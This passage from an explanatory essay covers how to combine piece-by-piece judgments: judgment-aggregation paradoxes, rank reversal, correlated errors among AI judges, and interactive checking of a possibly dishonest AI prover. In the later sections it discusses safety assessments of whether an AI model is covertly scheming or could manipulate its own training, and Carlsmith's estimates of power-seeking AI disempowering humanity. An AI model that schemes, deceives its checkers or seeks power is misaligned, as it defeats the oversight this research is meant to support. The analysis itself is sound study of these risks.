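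- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which opinions.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The theorem is that no rule meeting these conditions always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them logically.

The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe is enough to prove it for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the group accepts a claim depends only on how many people accept it. Two people accept *P* (the method is sound), two accept *Q* (the result matters), one accepts "*P* and *Q*", and the other two accept its negation. The group has to accept either the combined claim or its negation, but not both. So either two votes are enough for the group to accept a claim and one isn't, or one vote is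 enough and two aren't.

If two votes are enough, the group accepts *P* and accepts *Q* but rejects "*P* and *Q*". If one vote is enough and two aren't, it accepts "*P* and *Q*" but accepts neither *P* nor *Q*. Both outcomes are illogical. A similar pattern of votes proves the theorem for any larger odd number of people. With an even number, the proof only needs half to accept a claim and half to reject it, because the rule must then treat the claim and its negation alike.

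A group that wants consistent judgments therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Giving up anonymity doesn't help much. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes a later result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that covers a broad class of logics. They showed that if the group's judgment on each claim depends only on the votes on that claim, one person's judgments always prevail.

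Majority voting can still be safe if the group never faces certain patterns of opinions. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that it is safe if people can be placed in a single line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. Such a line exists when checkers differ only in how strict they are overall. Ana and Ben are strict about different things, so no such line exists for the three checkers.

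### Voting on the pieces or on the conclusion

The most practical way out is to give up systematicity. The group can vote on the pieces and derive the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion and ignore the majorities on the pieces. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, compare how often each procedure gives the true conclusion. They use the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority of independent voters is more reliable than a single voter if each is right more often than wrong.

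They found that voting on the pieces is clearly better if the group wants to reach the right answer without making a mistake along the way. If only the final answer matters, voting on the pieces is still usually better, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable.

Suppose a conclusion is true only if both of its pieces are true. Three checkers are each right about each piece 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent, which is often untrue of real checkers. The table gives the chance of a correct verdict.

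| The truth | Vote on the pieces | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both pieces are true | 61% | 49% |
| Only one piece is true | 83% | 89% |
| Both pieces are false | 95% | 98% |

Checkers voting on the conclusion say yes only if they accept both pieces, so this procedure rejects more conclusions than voting on the pieces. That makes it more reliable when the conclusion is false and less reliable when it is true. If each piece is as likely to be true as false, the two procedures are almost equally reliable overall, at 80.7% for voting on the pieces and 80.9% for voting on the conclusion. If each checker is right 80% of the time, voting on the pieces is more reliable, at 90.1% against 89.1%.

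The choice therefore depends mainly on which mistake is worse. A funder who can tolerate some failures and doesn't want to miss good projects should vote on the pieces. Engineers deciding whether a bridge is safe to open should worry more about a wrong yes, which is a reason to vote on the conclusion or require a larger majority on each piece.

Voting on the pieces also leaves a record of reasons. If someone later discovers that the method was flawed, the funder knows that the decision no longer stands. Applicants learn little from a direct two-to-one vote against funding when the two opponents disagree about what was wrong.

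### An option nobody wants can change the winner

Many decisions use scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose two transit line designs have scores from 0 to 10 for capacity and reliability. Design A scores 10 and 2, and design B scores 6 and 5. A council weights capacity at 0.6 and reliability at 0.4.

Before applying the weights, the council rescales each criterion, as is common, so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Design A is best on capacity and worst on reliability, so it scores 0.6. Design B is the reverse and scores 0.4, so A wins.

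Now somebody submits design C, which scores 0 for capacity and 2 for reliability. It is worse than B on both criteria and no better than A on either, so nobody would choose it. But adding C changes the capacity scale from 6–10 to 0–10, so B's capacity score of 6 becomes 0.6 instead of 0.

| Design | Capacity and reliability | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
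| B | 6 and 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 |
| C | 0 and 2 | – | 0 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Decision analysts call this *rank reversal*. Before C arrived, A's four-point lead on capacity was worth 0.6. Afterwards, the weight of 0.6 covered a range of ten points, so the same lead was worth only 0.24. B's three-point lead on reliability was worth 0.4 both times.

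The choice between A and B depends on whether four more points of capacity are worth more than three more points of reliability. The council never decided this directly. Its weights and the rescaling determined the answer, which changed when C stretched the scale. A contractor who wanted B to win could have submitted C for that purpose.

*PEJWAK* (2026), which examines a new scoring method, includes the same kind of test, adding an option that is worse than all the others on all five criteria. Such an option can change the order of the others only by stretching the scales. Fixing the ends of every scale in advance prevents this, because each option's score then doesn't depend on the other options. A change of scale doesn't always change the order, though. When options were removed one at a time in the test, each removal changed at least one scale, but five left the order intact.

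Fixing the scales makes the result stable, but not necessarily right. A always beats B by 0.68 to 0.56 if both scales run from 0 to 10, but B always wins by 0.76 to 0.6 if capacity runs from 0 to 10 and reliability from 2 to 5. The council therefore has to choose weights that fit the scales. If it meant capacity to have a weight of 0.6 over a range of four points, it needs a proportionally larger weight over a range of ten, and then A wins with or without C.

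### How often rankings fall apart

*Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 worked examples from 20 published scoring methods for such problems. The methods' inventors had chosen these examples to demonstrate their work, so nobody can dismiss any failures as artificial.

They first made each losing option somewhat worse, and the winner stayed the same in 26 of the 27 examples. This was a mild test because the changes were small, and adding an option as bad as design C could distort the result more. They then ran each method on every pair of options separately. In four examples, the pairwise rankings formed a cycle. In a similar test on real data, a method for ranking cryptocurrencies put BNB ahead of Litecoin, Litecoin ahead of Ether, and Ether ahead of BNB.

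Cabral and colleagues compared the ranking built from the pairs with the ranking of all the options together. The two disagreed in 13 of the 27 examples, or 48%. In most of these, the pairs still formed a sensible ranking. Many methods compare each option with a reference point calculated from all the options, and that point changes when the calculation includes only two of them.

*Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) notes that some type of rank reversal occurs with virtually every method for scoring options on several criteria. So if a judgment is split by having people compare options two at a time, the result may not match an overall comparison.

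Experts disagree about whether this is a fault. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), Belton and Gear first studied it systematically, in a popular method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. Cabral and colleagues report that others think a scoring method helps people form a preference, and that there is no true ranking for it to discover.

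Saaty and Vargas are right about some cases. A third bid might show that a tram can cost half as much as everyone thought, which is a good reason to reconsider the first two bids. The council can then change the scores or the weights and explain why. But design C gives no information about how much reliability is worth, so it shouldn't affect the choice between A and B.

### Letting a computer check the joins

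In mathematics, software can check that the pieces of an argument support its conclusion. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. The program rejects the proof if any step has a gap, and nobody has to combine votes or choose weights to get the result.

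The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts of AI-generated mathematics in October 2026 and that they contained a sign error. A proof assistant would probably have rejected the faulty step if someone had first translated the proofs into its language.

Once Lean has accepted a proof, people don't have to follow every step to know that the steps fit together, but they still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes, but accidentally defines a prime as any positive whole number divisible by 1 and itself. Every positive whole number fits that definition, so the theorem becomes trivial, and Lean would accept the proof anyway. But a specialist can usually read the definitions much faster than the proof.

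The same limit applies whenever people translate an ordinary claim into logic. According to the survey *SoK*, the guarantee covers the formula the software received, which may differ from the sentence somebody wrote. A wrong translation produces a "confidently wrong certificate", which can survive scrutiny that a plain opinion would not.

### How much of an ordinary judgment people can formalise

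In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to combine ordinary language with formal checking in a system that judges whether an AI agent did its job properly. A language model splits the user's request into small questions about what the agent did, answers them, and writes the rule for combining the answers in a formal language. A logic solver then applies the rule.

In one example, an agent must book a trip to Paris with a budget of $800. If the user flies, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight and a $300 hotel, which is within budget, but the flight arrives on March 16 and the hotel booking starts on March 15. A model reading the whole record could easily miss the one-day difference, but the solver will catch it if it has the right dates.

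Zhou and colleagues compared this with two other ways of using the same judging model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven AI agents.

| What the judge had to detect | Model judges the whole record | Model writes its own checks in Python | Small questions and a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Broken conditions in everyday tasks | 66% | 70% | 75% |
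| Made-up results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

The formal combination of the answers, which Zhou and colleagues credit for the improvement, probably explains only part of it. Python can determine that $750 is less than $800 as reliably as a solver can, yet the Python version did much worse at detecting made-up results. Much of the difference may come from the questions the system asked. Also, the answers treated as correct came from a vote among three AI models, including the judging model, so the figures measure agreement with those models rather than with people.

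Most of the remaining errors arose when the model split the request into conditions or extracted facts from the record. This is expected if the solver makes no mistakes, since errors can then come only from those two steps.

Arithmetic is the easiest part to formalise. *SoK* describes a system called VeriFin, which compares financial claims with companies' official filings and passes the calculations to a solver. It accepted none of 600 false claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92. A claim such as "unemployment is falling" is harder to formalise, because someone has to decide which months it covers and whether to use the first published figures or the revised ones. *SoK* found no agreed formal way of stating such details.

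Even a correct translation can miss what is wrong with a claim, because readers often infer more than the words imply. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews that mislead by omission. The previews are based on stories that readers can interpret properly only if they know, for example, why an event happened. A solver that confirms every statement in such a preview won't detect the false impression it gives.

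For a funding decision or a transit plan, people can still formalise the rule for combining the answers, even when the pieces remain a matter of judgment. The tram argument has three yes-or-no pieces, so there are eight possible sets of answers. The council can list all eight in a table and decide the verdict for each before anyone checks the pieces. It would then notice that a simple majority vote can approve a tram the city can't afford. Ten pieces give 1,024 sets of answers, too many to discuss one by one, but a short program can list every case in which the rule would approve an unaffordable tram.

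## Combining uncertain answers

A rule for combining answers gives the right verdict only if the answers are right. Checkers make mistakes, and often they can say only that the city can probably afford the tram. Small doubts about the pieces can add up to a large doubt about the whole, depending on whether the answers tend to be wrong together.

### Twenty steps and one flaw

Suppose an argument has 20 steps, a different person checks each one, and the argument fails if anyone rejects a step. The checkers wrongly reject 5% of sound steps and catch 80% of flawed ones. A sound argument then passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. An argument with one flawed step passes only if 19 people accept the sound steps and one person misses the flaw, which has probability 0.95¹⁹ × 0.2, or about 8%.

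If half of the arguments are sound and the others have one flaw each, 83% of the arguments that pass are sound. But 41% of those that fail are also sound, so a rejection is only weak evidence that an argument is flawed. Ought's film experiment had a similar result. Other rules give a different balance between passing flawed arguments and rejecting sound ones, as the table shows for checkers who make mistakes independently.

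| Rule | Sound argument passes | Argument with one flaw passes |
|---|---|---|
| One checker per step, one rejection sinks it | 36% | 8% |
| One checker per step, two rejections sink it | 74% | 45% |
| A second checker must confirm any rejection | 95% | 34% |
| Three checkers per step, the majority decides | 86% | 9% |

Accepting an argument despite one rejection is a bad way to save sound arguments. In two thirds of the cases where this rule lets a flawed argument through, a checker had found the flaw. Requiring a second checker to confirm each rejection adds only about one check on average for a sound argument, but then two people have to recognize a real flaw before the argument is rejected. Using three checkers per step works well both for accepting sound arguments and for catching flaws, but it takes three times as many checks.

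### When checkers make the same mistakes

The last row of the table depends on what "catch 80% of flaws" means. It could mean that each checker has an 80% chance of noticing any given flaw, in which case a second and third checker help a lot. Or it could mean that every checker notices the same 80% of flaws and misses the rest, in which case adding checkers doesn't help. A single checker has the same success rate in both cases.

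Statisticians describe the situations in between with an effective number of checkers,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the actual number and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and *n*ₑ equals *n*. If everyone always errs together, *ρ* is 1 and the whole group is worth one checker. For any *ρ* above 0, *n*ₑ can never exceed 1/*ρ*, however many people join.

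*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine AI models from seven model families. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Kohli's effective numbers for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 across this and two similar datasets. That comparison favours people, because the answers that counted as correct were the majority view of 100 people.

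More capable models don't solve the problem of correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges based on small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

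Adding weak judges can make a panel less accurate even if it makes the panel more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority votes were right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

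Human checkers who read the same briefing also miss what it leaves out. Adding more readers of that briefing helps less than having an engineer estimate the tram's cost from the plans and an accountant estimate it from what similar lines cost.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

A series of checks can sometimes guarantee an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful and possibly dishonest prover. In their main example, an AI model has written a conference schedule and claims that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists all *J* requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. The organiser then draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them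 with the original records.

If the schedule has a conflict, each draw hits it with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model says. The organiser carries out a check correctly with probability *c*. A bad schedule therefore passes one check with probability at most

*q* = 1 − *c*/*J*

and passes *n* checks with probability at most *q*ⁿ. The organiser keeps going until this falls below a limit fixed in advance, such as 5%, and rejects the schedule if any check fails. A good schedule survives with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ, where *a* is the chance that the model supplies the right entries. Each extra check makes it harder for both bad and good schedules to pass, so a review can be too long as well as too short.

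With 100 requirements and *c* = 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 checks to reach the 5% limit. If every mistake by the organiser led to a rejection, a good schedule would almost never pass that many checks. Random draws are wasteful here because they often repeat requirements. Going through the whole list twice takes 200 checks and would catch any given conflict 99% of the time, provided the organiser's errors are independent between the two passes.

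Random checks work much better when a false claim has to fail many of the possible checks. For example, in multiplying two large tables of numbers, a quick randomised test exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these tests with redoing the whole multiplication by hand, for the same total effort. They want to accept at most 5% of wrong results and reject at most 10% of right ones. Their upper bounds on these error rates are 3.3% and 8.9% for the five tests, which meet both targets. Both bounds are 6.2% for the full multiplication, which misses the 5% target.

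But no people took part, and Zhang and colleagues chose the figures for how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, both of its error bounds fall to 3.4% and it beats the five tests. The method also applies only to claims that are definitely true or false. Even among those, a strategic or financial argument usually resembles the schedule more than the multiplication, because a single unexpected problem, like the tunnel in the schedule, can affect one piece and leave the others looking fine.

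### Ten favourable papers

Often the evidence is many separate studies that support the same conclusion, rather than one argument with 20 steps. Bowkis and colleagues consider an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that a new AI model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that such an assessment can be badly overconfident even if no single study behind it is wrong. They describe ten papers that each give evidence that the model is safe, and that all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. They give no numbers, but it is easy to supply some.

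Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone reads the papers. Each paper has a 0.9 chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 0.3 chance if it isn't, so a favourable result is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, to 59,049 to 1 in favour of safety.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory is false, and that in this case each paper has a 0.9 chance of a favourable result whether or not the model is safe. If the model is safe, the chance of ten favourable papers is 0.9¹⁰, about 0.349. If it isn't, the chance is

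0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005 + 0.0697

Dividing the first number by the second gives odds of about 5 to 1 that the model is safe. The chance that it is unsafe is therefore about one in six, rather than one in 59,050 as it had seemed.

| Favourable papers | Odds of safety if the papers are independent | Odds with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
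| 3 | 27 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

Papers after the third add almost nothing. Even a thousand would leave the odds at 5 to 1, because the main remaining risk is that the theory is false, and none of the papers tests that.

Careful checkers can't prevent this. Suppose ten people each check one paper, and each allows for the 20% chance that the theory is false. Each correctly reports that their paper makes safety 2.1 times likelier. If someone then multiplies the ten answers, the result is about 2,000 to 1, which is still 400 times too high. The mistake is in the multiplication, so nobody who sees only one paper can notice it.

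Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such links between studies. Research agents that are copies of one model have the same blind spots, human reviewers share biases, and studies in one field borrow each other's methods and assumptions. Some links are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique. Someone who compares the studies two at a time can miss others. (If you toss two coins, any two of the statements "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the coins match" are independent, but knowing whether two are true determines the third.) Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, all the studies that assumed it couldn't do so fail at once.

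In most sciences, later experiments expose overconfident conclusions, but a laboratory that wrongly concludes its new model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error. According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate and amplification don't help much here because both rely on the pieces being straightforward to combine, as when a conclusion follows logically from its premises. In a safety assessment, each piece is a probability, and the pieces depend on each other in complicated ways.

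How serious this is in practice depends on how often studies rest on the same doubtful assumption, and nobody has measured this for alignment research. The experiments with AI judges make it likely that AI researchers share errors, but the experiments used short questions rather than whole studies.

### Six premises about AI risk

Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made one of the best-known piece-by-piece strategic assessments. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he asks how likely AI systems seeking power against human wishes are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He splits the question into six premises, estimates how likely each is assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities.

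Other people then gave their own probabilities for the same six premises. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo were two of the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's draft. The last column gives the median estimates from a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Carlsmith reports these medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

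| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Super-forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 25% | 77% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 25% |
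| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| *Product* | 5% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.2% |
| *Overall estimate* | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 1% |

Carlsmith published his 5% estimate in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. He never thought the figure was precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

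Splitting the argument into six premises showed where people disagreed, though it didn't produce agreement. Aschenbrenner's estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's, although the two agree on three of the premises. They differ on how soon such systems will exist, whether humanity could recover from the first disasters, and how bad a future under AI control would be. Critics can also challenge one part of the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that Carlsmith's reasoning and similar arguments need a strong version of the claim that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, and that the usual defences of this claim don't establish it.

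The superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of their medians. Such a gap can arise without anyone making a mistake, because multiplying medians can give a figure that hardly anyone believes. Suppose three people judge two premises. Ana gives them 20% and 90%, Ben 90% and 20%, and Chloe 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But Ana and Ben each put the chance of both at 18%, so the median of the three overall estimates is 18%. Multiplying each person's own numbers before pooling avoids this problem, but it requires everyone to judge every premise.

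### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is also well above the product of his own answers, and he was among the reviewers who suspected that the method itself produced low numbers. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this problem several years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a probability of 50%, which multiplies to about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers now implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

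Yudkowsky sees three problems. People forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or they try to but don't adjust their estimates enough. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who adds enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. For example, 20 stages that are each 99% certain will all happen 82% of the time, but someone who never gives a stage more than 90% will put the chance at 12%.

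The earlier stages can have a large effect. Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at controlling AI, and two disasters each have a 10% chance under competent governments and a 90% chance under incompetent ones. Each disaster has a 50% chance overall, so treating them as independent gives a 25% chance of both. The correct figure is 41%, because the first disaster is strong evidence that governments are incompetent, which raises the chance of the second to 82%. Ignoring a shared cause made the conclusion look too certain with the ten papers, but here it makes the conclusion look too unlikely, because the conclusion requires both disasters to happen.

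Yudkowsky had called the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether frozen people will ever be revived a ridiculous example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that his probabilities did assume the earlier steps had succeeded. For instance, he gave a low probability to revival being too expensive because a world with the technology to revive people would probably also have very cheap computers. He left out other routes to revival because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, and that his first version had too many categories for "other" problems. But he notes that businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and says this works much better than guessing the total.

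Silver's low starting figure may also have been reasonable. *Multiple stage fallacy*, another account of the case, suggests that his clearer error was to imply that even after succeeding at four stages, Trump would have only a 50% chance at each remaining one.

Carlsmith accepts that his method may be biased, and that his figure is a lower limit because a catastrophe could happen in ways his premises don't cover. But he argues that using few premises can hide how many things must happen for the conclusion to be true. As a test, he reworked the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence because he already knew the answer he had reached with six.

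A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* commented that a 5% chance of disaster means being 95% confident that there won't be one, which seemed to the reader far too confident. Nate Soares, the reviewer who put the risk above 77%, thought the report should have listed what has to go right for humanity to survive.

But that list would have the opposite bias. If survival requires avoiding ten separate dangers, and a cautious person gives each a 10% chance, the total risk comes to 65%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone can make an event look likely in this way. Working out both versions is useful because a large gap between them means at least some of the numbers are wrong. Asking people for a direct estimate as well is another easy check, though neither check shows which figure to trust.

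### Conditional questions and networks

Both kinds of error become smaller if checkers answer conditional questions. For the fifth premise, it is better to ask whether humanity would regain control after companies had ignored warnings, released unsafe systems anyway and let them do a trillion dollars of damage. "Could humanity regain control?" is too vague. Conditional questions require a longer briefing, because the checker has to know what can be inferred from the earlier answers.

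For the ten papers, one checker can estimate the chance that the theory is false. The others can then estimate how likely their paper's result would be for a safe model and for a scheming one, first assuming the theory is true and then assuming it is false. If a checker answers 0.9 for both models assuming the theory is false, the paper's result doesn't help distinguish a safe model from a scheming one in that case.

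One way to combine such answers is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain claim, arrows run from each claim to those that depend on it, and a table at each point gives the probabilities. The network for the ten papers has twelve points, one for the model's safety, one for the theory and one for each paper. Each paper needs four probabilities and the other two points need one each, so people have to estimate 42 numbers. If any claim might depend on any combination of the others, they would have to estimate 4,095.

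Engineers have tried these networks in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) uses one to derive confidence in the main claim from confidence in the evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) illustrates why the links matter with an argument that an AI system won't enable serious cyberattacks. Several claims treated as independent must all hold, and the paper warns that confidence in a realistic argument of this kind may fall towards zero. *Safe AI* (2022) cautions that Bayesian networks and related methods can also give implausible results.

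A network is most useful when people know what the pieces have in common but can't do the arithmetic in their heads. It can't correct for a shared assumption that nobody has thought of. For example, a network built from the ten papers without a point for the theory would still calculate odds of 59,049 to 1.

### Fewer, more informative studies

The fewer studies an assessment relies on, the fewer links between them there are to miss. But if an AI agent chooses the ten most important papers out of a thousand, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies that capture the findings of the whole body of research. A second agent would see only these new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the rest, and its success would measure how good the new studies are. People could then check a handful of studies thoroughly. However, if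 the original research all relies on a false theory, new studies that rely on the same theory could predict its conclusions very well.

It is better to choose studies for the doubts they could remove. Suppose the laboratory tests the theory itself instead of commissioning an eleventh paper, and the chance that the theory is false drops from 20% to 2%. The odds of safety rise from 5:1 to 50:1. Studies that rely on different assumptions help too. If five of the ten papers depend on one theory and five on another, and each theory independently has a 20% chance of being false, the odds are 24:1. In both cases, someone has to look across all the papers to see what they have in common.

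### Limiting the weight of one argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a remedy that doesn't require finding the shared assumption. His *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) distinguishes two ways to reach a decision. In *sequence thinking*, a person splits the decision into key questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, the person considers the decision from several perspectives, sees what each implies, and limits the influence of any that is very uncertain, however dramatic its conclusion. For example, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than if the figure were 10.

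Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards colonising space. A sequence thinker estimates the good that each does per dollar, then reduces the estimates for various doubts. In Karnofsky's example, cuts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% leave 1/8,000 of the space charity's original figure, while two cuts of 50% leave a quarter of the vaccination charity's. If space research was first estimated to be a million times as valuable, it would still come out 500 times as valuable. A cluster thinker would treat this calculation as one point in favour of space research. The vaccination charity's better organisation, its expert support and the good record of similar charities could together outweigh it.

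The ten papers give a reason for such limits. If a whole line of evidence has a 20% chance of looking just as favourable when its conclusion is false, it can't improve the odds of that conclusion by more than a factor of five, however strong it looks. Long chains of reasoning about unfamiliar subjects probably fail in this way quite often. Unlike a network, a limit on their weight guards against mistakes that nobody has identified.

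But it is hard to say how strict the limit should be. Karnofsky admits that cluster thinking is hard to make explicit, and someone who dislikes a conclusion can always call the argument for it uncertain. The perspectives may also share a source, for example if the experts based their opinion on the charity's track record. And a strict limit will sometimes lead people to dismiss a strange argument that is correct. Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, but he prefers sequence thinking for discussion and for discovering surprising ideas, because it makes every assumption visible. A funder can follow him by using a claim tree to find a proposal's weakest step, then treating the tree's result as one consideration among several when deciding whether to fund it.

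## Comparing scores for the parts with judgment of the whole

A funder who treats a claim tree as one consideration among several still has to decide which to trust when the tree and an experienced reviewer disagree. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared combining scores for the parts by a rule with judging the whole, mostly in hiring, university admissions and medicine, where predictions can later be checked against outcomes. The results in those fields favour the rule. There is less evidence from research funding and intelligence analysis, and it is less encouraging.

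### Formulas against experts

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining the same facts about a person. In the *clinical* method, an expert thinks the facts over, sometimes discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a judgment. In the *mechanical* method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction.

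Paul Meehl first compared expert judgment with mechanical prediction in a 1954 book, when only a few studies existed. In a later preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wrote that the studies since then "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way". Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 of them in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts were substantially better in 6–16%, with little difference in the rest.

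The gap is larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies in which experts and a formula predicted how the same kinds of employees or students would do. The experts had all the information the formula had, and often more. The table shows how strongly each prediction correlated with the outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

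| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's figures apply when people keep improving it as they collect more data. If they work it out on one group and apply it unchanged to the next, it loses its advantage for two of the five outcomes, though the experts still don't outperform it. The near tie in the last row depends heavily on one sample of 38 students, in which teachers' ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54. Those teachers also had a measure of achievement that the formula left out. Without that sample, the experts' average would be about 0.38.

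Experts predict less accurately than formulas mainly because they are inconsistent. Someone choosing between applicants may count test scores heavily for one and lightly for another, believing that each case calls for it. Kuncel and colleagues explain that such adjustments usually make predictions worse. A formula that applies the average weights behind an expert's past judgments to every case tends to predict better than the expert.

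These comparisons test only the last step of splitting a judgment, because both sides started from the same pieces, which somebody had already chosen and measured.

### Equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that the formula works even without good weights. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) summarises five studies in which people predicted something from several scores. Dawes and a colleague compared these people with a formula that imitated them, with formulas whose weights were random except for having the right sign, and with a formula that put all the scores on the same scale and weighted them equally. The table again gives correlations with the true answer.

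| What people predicted | People | Formula imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
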